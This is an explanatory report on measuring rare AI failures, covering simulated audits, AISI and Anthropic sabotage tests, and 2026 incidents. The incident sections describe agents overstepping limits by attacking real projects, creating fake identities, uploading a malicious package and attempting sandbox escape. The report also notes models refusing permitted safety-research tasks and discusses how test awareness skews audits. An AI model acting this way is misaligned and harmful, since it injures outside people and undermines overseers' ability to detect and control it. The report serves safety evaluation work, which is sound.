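A forecast can fail even when the distribution stays the same. The model in the earlier example always fails on a phrasing found in one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing that phrasing. The ten highest scores would then come from other prompts, and the line through them might predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails 1% of the time. But 100,000 prompts would almost certainly include the phrasing, and the worst would fail every time. The rule of three is safer because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution,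 but with 1,000 prompts it can only put the failure rate below 0.3%.

A team can look for such problems by making forecasts it can check. It could fit the line to 1,000 logged prompts and forecast the worst of 50,000 others. It could also use one month's prompts to forecast the next month's, or leave out a whole language or group of customers and forecast the results for that group. If the forecasts are repeatedly too low, the team shouldn't rely on them for larger numbers of prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing after release, using the highest failure probability seen so far as a warning of how close the model is to failing. The team could also use new traffic to check whether the line still fits.

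The assumption matters most when the test prompts are attacks. A forecast built on attack prompts estimates what would happen if many more attacks of the same kind arrived. This helps judge how long a model would withstand attackers who don't adapt. One model generated all the prompts in the main test from one set of instructions, so a different source of attacks could produce a different trend.

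Attack prompts can also provide a minimum for the overall failure rate. Suppose one in every 100,000 prompts that a product receives resembles the attacks, and such prompts fail 0.1% of the time on average. Those prompts alone would cause one failure in every 100 million prompts received. The overall rate could be far higher, because the attacks provide no information about the other 99,999 prompts in every 100,000.

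Jones and colleagues came closer to ordinary use in a second experiment. They generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions like those a business might give an assistant for sales, medicine or education, and combined them with multiple-choice questions that let the model choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. When no bad choice in the sample had a probability above 50%, which is when a forecast would be most useful, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

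The forecasting method can therefore work on prompts that aren't attacks. But a model wrote the instructions, and every question was designed to offer a bad option. The experiment doesn't measure how often a real customer's assistant would face such a choice, or what it would do if it had to write its own answer.

A developer with logs of real prompts could combine a targeted search with random sampling. When it picks prompts from its own logs, it knows how likely it was to pick each one, so it can calculate the weights. Following Uesato and colleagues, the developer could train a predictor on the failures of earlier models to mark the riskiest prompts.

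Suppose the predictor marks 1% of the logged prompts as risky. The developer tests 50,000 of those and 50,000 of the rest, and sees 20 failures in the risky group and none in the other. The estimated contribution of each group to the overall failure rate is

risky prompts: 0.01 × 20/50,000 = 4 in a million

other prompts: 0.99 × 0/50,000 = 0.

The developer's best estimate is 4 failures per million prompts. By the rule of three, however, the prompts that the predictor considers safe could be failing up to 3 times in 50,000, which would add 59 failures per million. Testing more of the risky prompts would make the estimate of 4 more precise but would not change the 59. To lower the upper limit on the overall rate, the developer has to test more of the prompts that the predictor considers safe.

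## Testing agents in simulated tasks

An agent can work with its tools for hours, producing a long series of actions instead of a single answer. Testers want to know whether it will do anything harmful or unauthorized in that time. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes this kind of testing from capability testing, which measures only what a model can do.

Long tasks give a model many chances to fail. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a harmful course of action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 5% for 50 steps and 85% for 1,881, the number of actions in one run that Anthropic later investigated. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent builds on what it has already done, but a short test can still miss a failure that is likely in a long task.

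### How an automated audit works

An agent that misbehaves on real systems can hurt someone, so testers often have other models simulate the systems. Anthropic and AISI both use versions of Petri, an open-source auditing tool from October 2025. A typical audit has four steps:

1. A person or a model writes a scenario, which describes the agent's task, its tools and an opportunity to misbehave.
2. An auditor model acts out the scenario. It writes the user's messages and invents a reply whenever the target model uses a tool, so no command actually runs.
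3. If the target refuses or remarks that the situation looks fake, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge reads the transcript and decides whether the target misbehaved.

Testing an agent in simulated tasks is an adversarial search over situations. The auditor changes the task, the obstacles and the tool outputs, rather than the wording of a request as in a prompt-level attack. Because the auditor is trying to produce a failure, the share of audits that end in one does not measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

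Returning to an earlier point in an audit and continuing from there creates a new branch, which also complicates counting how often the target mentions that it may be in a test. If an audit has four branches and the target mentions this in only the first two, the audit counts as zero when only the last branch is scored, one when a mention in any branch is enough, and one-half when the branches are averaged. Researchers should specify which method they use.

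### AISI's search for research sabotage

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and was asked to improve, change or monitor a model. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work would alter the target model, and whether the agent worked alone or with a user.

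The team found no confirmed sabotage. The automated judge flagged a small share of runs, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Missed sabotage is a bigger concern than false alarms, because the team had no confirmed case to tune the judge on.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also refused many of the tasks, such as research to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself. These refusals left fewer runs in which sabotage could appear. Souly and colleagues add that they tested only one route to harm, and that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

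The team put much of its effort into realism. It reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and built a simulated version with the same tools. It then took tasks its staff had given Claude Code, ran them in the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the stakes were unusually high. Better simulation can't fully solve this problem, since some of the risks testers care about arise only in tasks that models rarely receive.

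In a follow-up on four newer Claude models, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage. The two newest, Mythos Preview and a preview of Opus 4.7, almost never refused, so refusals can't explain why they committed none. The follow-up also tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the testers generated transcripts containing sabotage, cut them off after the first act, after two-thirds of the acts or at the end, and had the tested model take over from there. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

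An audit that always starts from a clean record would have missed this. But the target models had not produced the earlier actions themselves, and a model that notices this may behave differently. AISI calls such noticing "prefill awareness" and measured it alongside the models' awareness of being tested.

### The July 2026 incident

On July 28, three months after the case study came out, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* traces the data to a cyber test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

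In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 19 in all. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

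Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public instructions for other agents working on the same challenge to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The rate also applies only to unusual conditions. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within its scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid attacking through the internet or deceiving people, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

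The incident doesn't contradict the April case study, which tested other models for a different kind of misconduct. But it shows that finding no misconduct in one set of situations can reveal little about how a model will behave in another. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

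### What Anthropic's audits had missed

Anthropic had found similar behavior in its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by how the agents got online. AISI deliberately gave its agents access, while a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's agents.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving four models and seven runs. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

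Anthropic audits its models before release, so this incident tested those audits more directly than AISI's did. The company concluded that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no in-scope solution.

Random testing could easily have missed the problem too. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed an agent could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A tester who read 3,000 of those transcripts, chosen at random, would have had an 88% chance of seeing none of the six. A simulated audit can find such a failure much faster, but only if someone thinks of the right kind of scenario.

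### Replaying the attack with edited evidence

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief caused the attack by changing the evidence and running the model again.

The researchers used compaction, a routine feature of long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers produced a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then made as many as 16 further edits. One edit stated that the attack would affect real people, and another stated that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software. Mythos 5 resumed the task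 from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the tool replies.

Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, which puts the true rate above about 89% at 95% confidence. The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with an interval of about 3% to 31%).

The edits did change what Mythos 5 said about the attack. The researchers asked the model, in separate copies of the same situation, whether continuing would be harmful and out of scope. After about four edits, it usually said yes. Asking only for the model's judgment would therefore have made it look much safer than its actions did.

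Most other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The replay also began with an attack already underway, and models may be more likely to continue an attack than to start one.

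Anthropic ran similar experiments on the PyPI incident. When the tool output stated unambiguously that the server was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. In another experiment, a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the latest message, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. This may help explain why a warning inside AISI's long summary sometimes failed. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would often put such a warning in the system prompt or the user's message instead.

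Both investigations concluded that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that allowed it to continue. Anthropic showed each tool reply from the PyPI run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the replies as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged the system to be real for about 1% of its actions. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

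### From one transcript to many scenarios

Replaying an incident can explain it, but can't show how widespread the behavior is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested eight models on 100 simulated cyber challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, which put the model in the position of an agent that had already worked for hours. They counted how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

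Anthropic built its own simulated challenges that an agent could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person. It also created coding tasks unrelated to cybersecurity that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what it can reach.

| Model | AISI: attempted to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action in a cyber challenge | Anthropic: attempted to leave the sandbox |
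|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the cyber challenges, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 misbehaved most often. But their rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100, partly because Anthropic counted earlier actions in an attack, while the AISI figures in the table cover only the final stage. Anthropic also warns that its auditor tries to provoke misbehavior, so its rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Neither team's figure measures how often the model misbehaves in general.

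Mythos 5 doesn't stand out in the same way in the sandbox tests. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

AISI recorded no attacks by either Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.5, but the models' reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. AISI ran Opus 5.5 three times on each scenario, for 300 runs in total. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its attack rate is 1% if all the runs were independent, but 3% if repeated runs of a scenario always turned out the same way.

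The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the maximum amount of text it could handle before using all its turns.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI had first used the 100 scenarios in September to compare three OpenAI models with their cyber filters off. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The later investigation found a similar rate for Astra, 32%. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

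A model wrote the scenarios with guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behavior, so they were not a random sample of cyber tests. The researchers also picked the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs on these ten. After the researchers clarified the instructions by adding one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

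In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. Such messages are standard in software for testing agents, but they make it hard to tell whether Astra would have obeyed a person who said no. A test where the operator explicitly refuses permission would answer that.

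By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security rules across OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Both findings could be correct, because a model can do better on average and worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

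### How evaluation awareness biases a measured rate

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested or is in a simulation. It can raise the measured failure rate if the model concludes its targets are fake and attacks more freely than it would in reality, or lower the rate if the model suspects someone is testing its conduct and behaves better than usual.

Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model recognizes the test, *r* its failure rate in those runs and *u* its failure rate in the others. The measured rate is

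(1 − *a*) × *u* + *a* × *r*.

Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing, and recognizes the test in half of all runs. If it treats the targets as fake in those runs and attacks in 40% of them, the measured rate is 25%. If it never attacks in those runs, the measured rate is 5%. In either case, a tester who sees only the total can't tell that the model attacks 10% of the time when it suspects nothing.

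Models don't always say when they recognize a test, so discarding the runs in which they mention one would not solve the problem. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the scenario was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question may have suggested the answer.

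A stated belief may also be an excuse for an attack rather than its cause. Astra once dismissed a file's 64-character fingerprint as fake, claiming to have counted only 63 characters. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated.

The two kinds of awareness make AISI's results for different models harder to interpret. Astra stated that its tool replies were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for every other model. Astra's rate of 32% may therefore be higher than it would be on real systems. The newer Claude models often suspected an alignment test, so their near-zero rates may be too low.

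Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. They note that models have made the same claim outside simulations, and that OpenAI has reported a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in internal deployment traffic. An agent that attacks whenever it thinks its surroundings are fake will sometimes attack real ones. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, since it might behave differently without that suspicion.

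### Why newer Claude models attacked less

AISI and Anthropic both found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks changes in training are the likely reason. Its best evidence comes from comparing the released Mythos 5 with a second version trained from the same intermediate copy. The second version received more training on tasks that reward appropriate behavior, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. A judge scored both versions for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The second version averaged about 2.8, and the released version about 4.1.

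Anthropic left an early set of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the omission a mistake. It also found that biased reasoning became less common during the training of Opus 5, although nobody was tracking it at the time.

Järviniemi and colleagues are less confident that the newer models are better aligned. These models recognized AISI's scenarios as alignment tests much more often than Mythos 5 did, and that alone could explain the lower attack rates. AISI also lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the newer models.

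Anthropic's comparison is stronger evidence about training, because the two versions had a common origin. But it measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, so a version that was better at spotting tests could also have scored better. Anthropic could separate these explanations by measuring how often each version identifies a scenario as a test. If the rates were equal and the version with extra training still attacked less, test awareness would be unlikely to explain the difference.

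In Anthropic's cyber challenges, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided less often than Mythos 5 that their environment was simulated, and took severely harmful actions less often when they did. Both differences may help explain why the newer models improved. But the newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, each time after saying they believed the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

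### Whether such behavior is likely in ordinary use

Anthropic considers the behavior in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. It has some evidence for this. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. The cyber filters on its public models would also have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. UK AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

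However, those transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training, so they don't show how often the model fails for customers. The sandbox results also suggest that the problem isn't limited to tasks that involve attacking someone. In simulated software and data tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, with no instruction to attack anyone. Anthropic doesn't know how often users set such tasks by accident.

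The ordinary rate of this kind of failure is

share of real tasks with these conditions × failure rate under them.

Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time when it can't finish a task within its limits and sees a harmful way around them. If one real task in 100,000 creates that situation, the model will misbehave in three tasks per million. If one in 1,000 does, it will misbehave in 300 per million. Simulated audits help estimate how often the model misbehaves in that situation, although it may act differently if it suspects a test. They don't measure how often the situation arises in real use. A developer could estimate that by having people check a random sample of its customers' agent tasks for impossible goals and unclear permissions, then replay those tasks with simulated tools to see what the model does.
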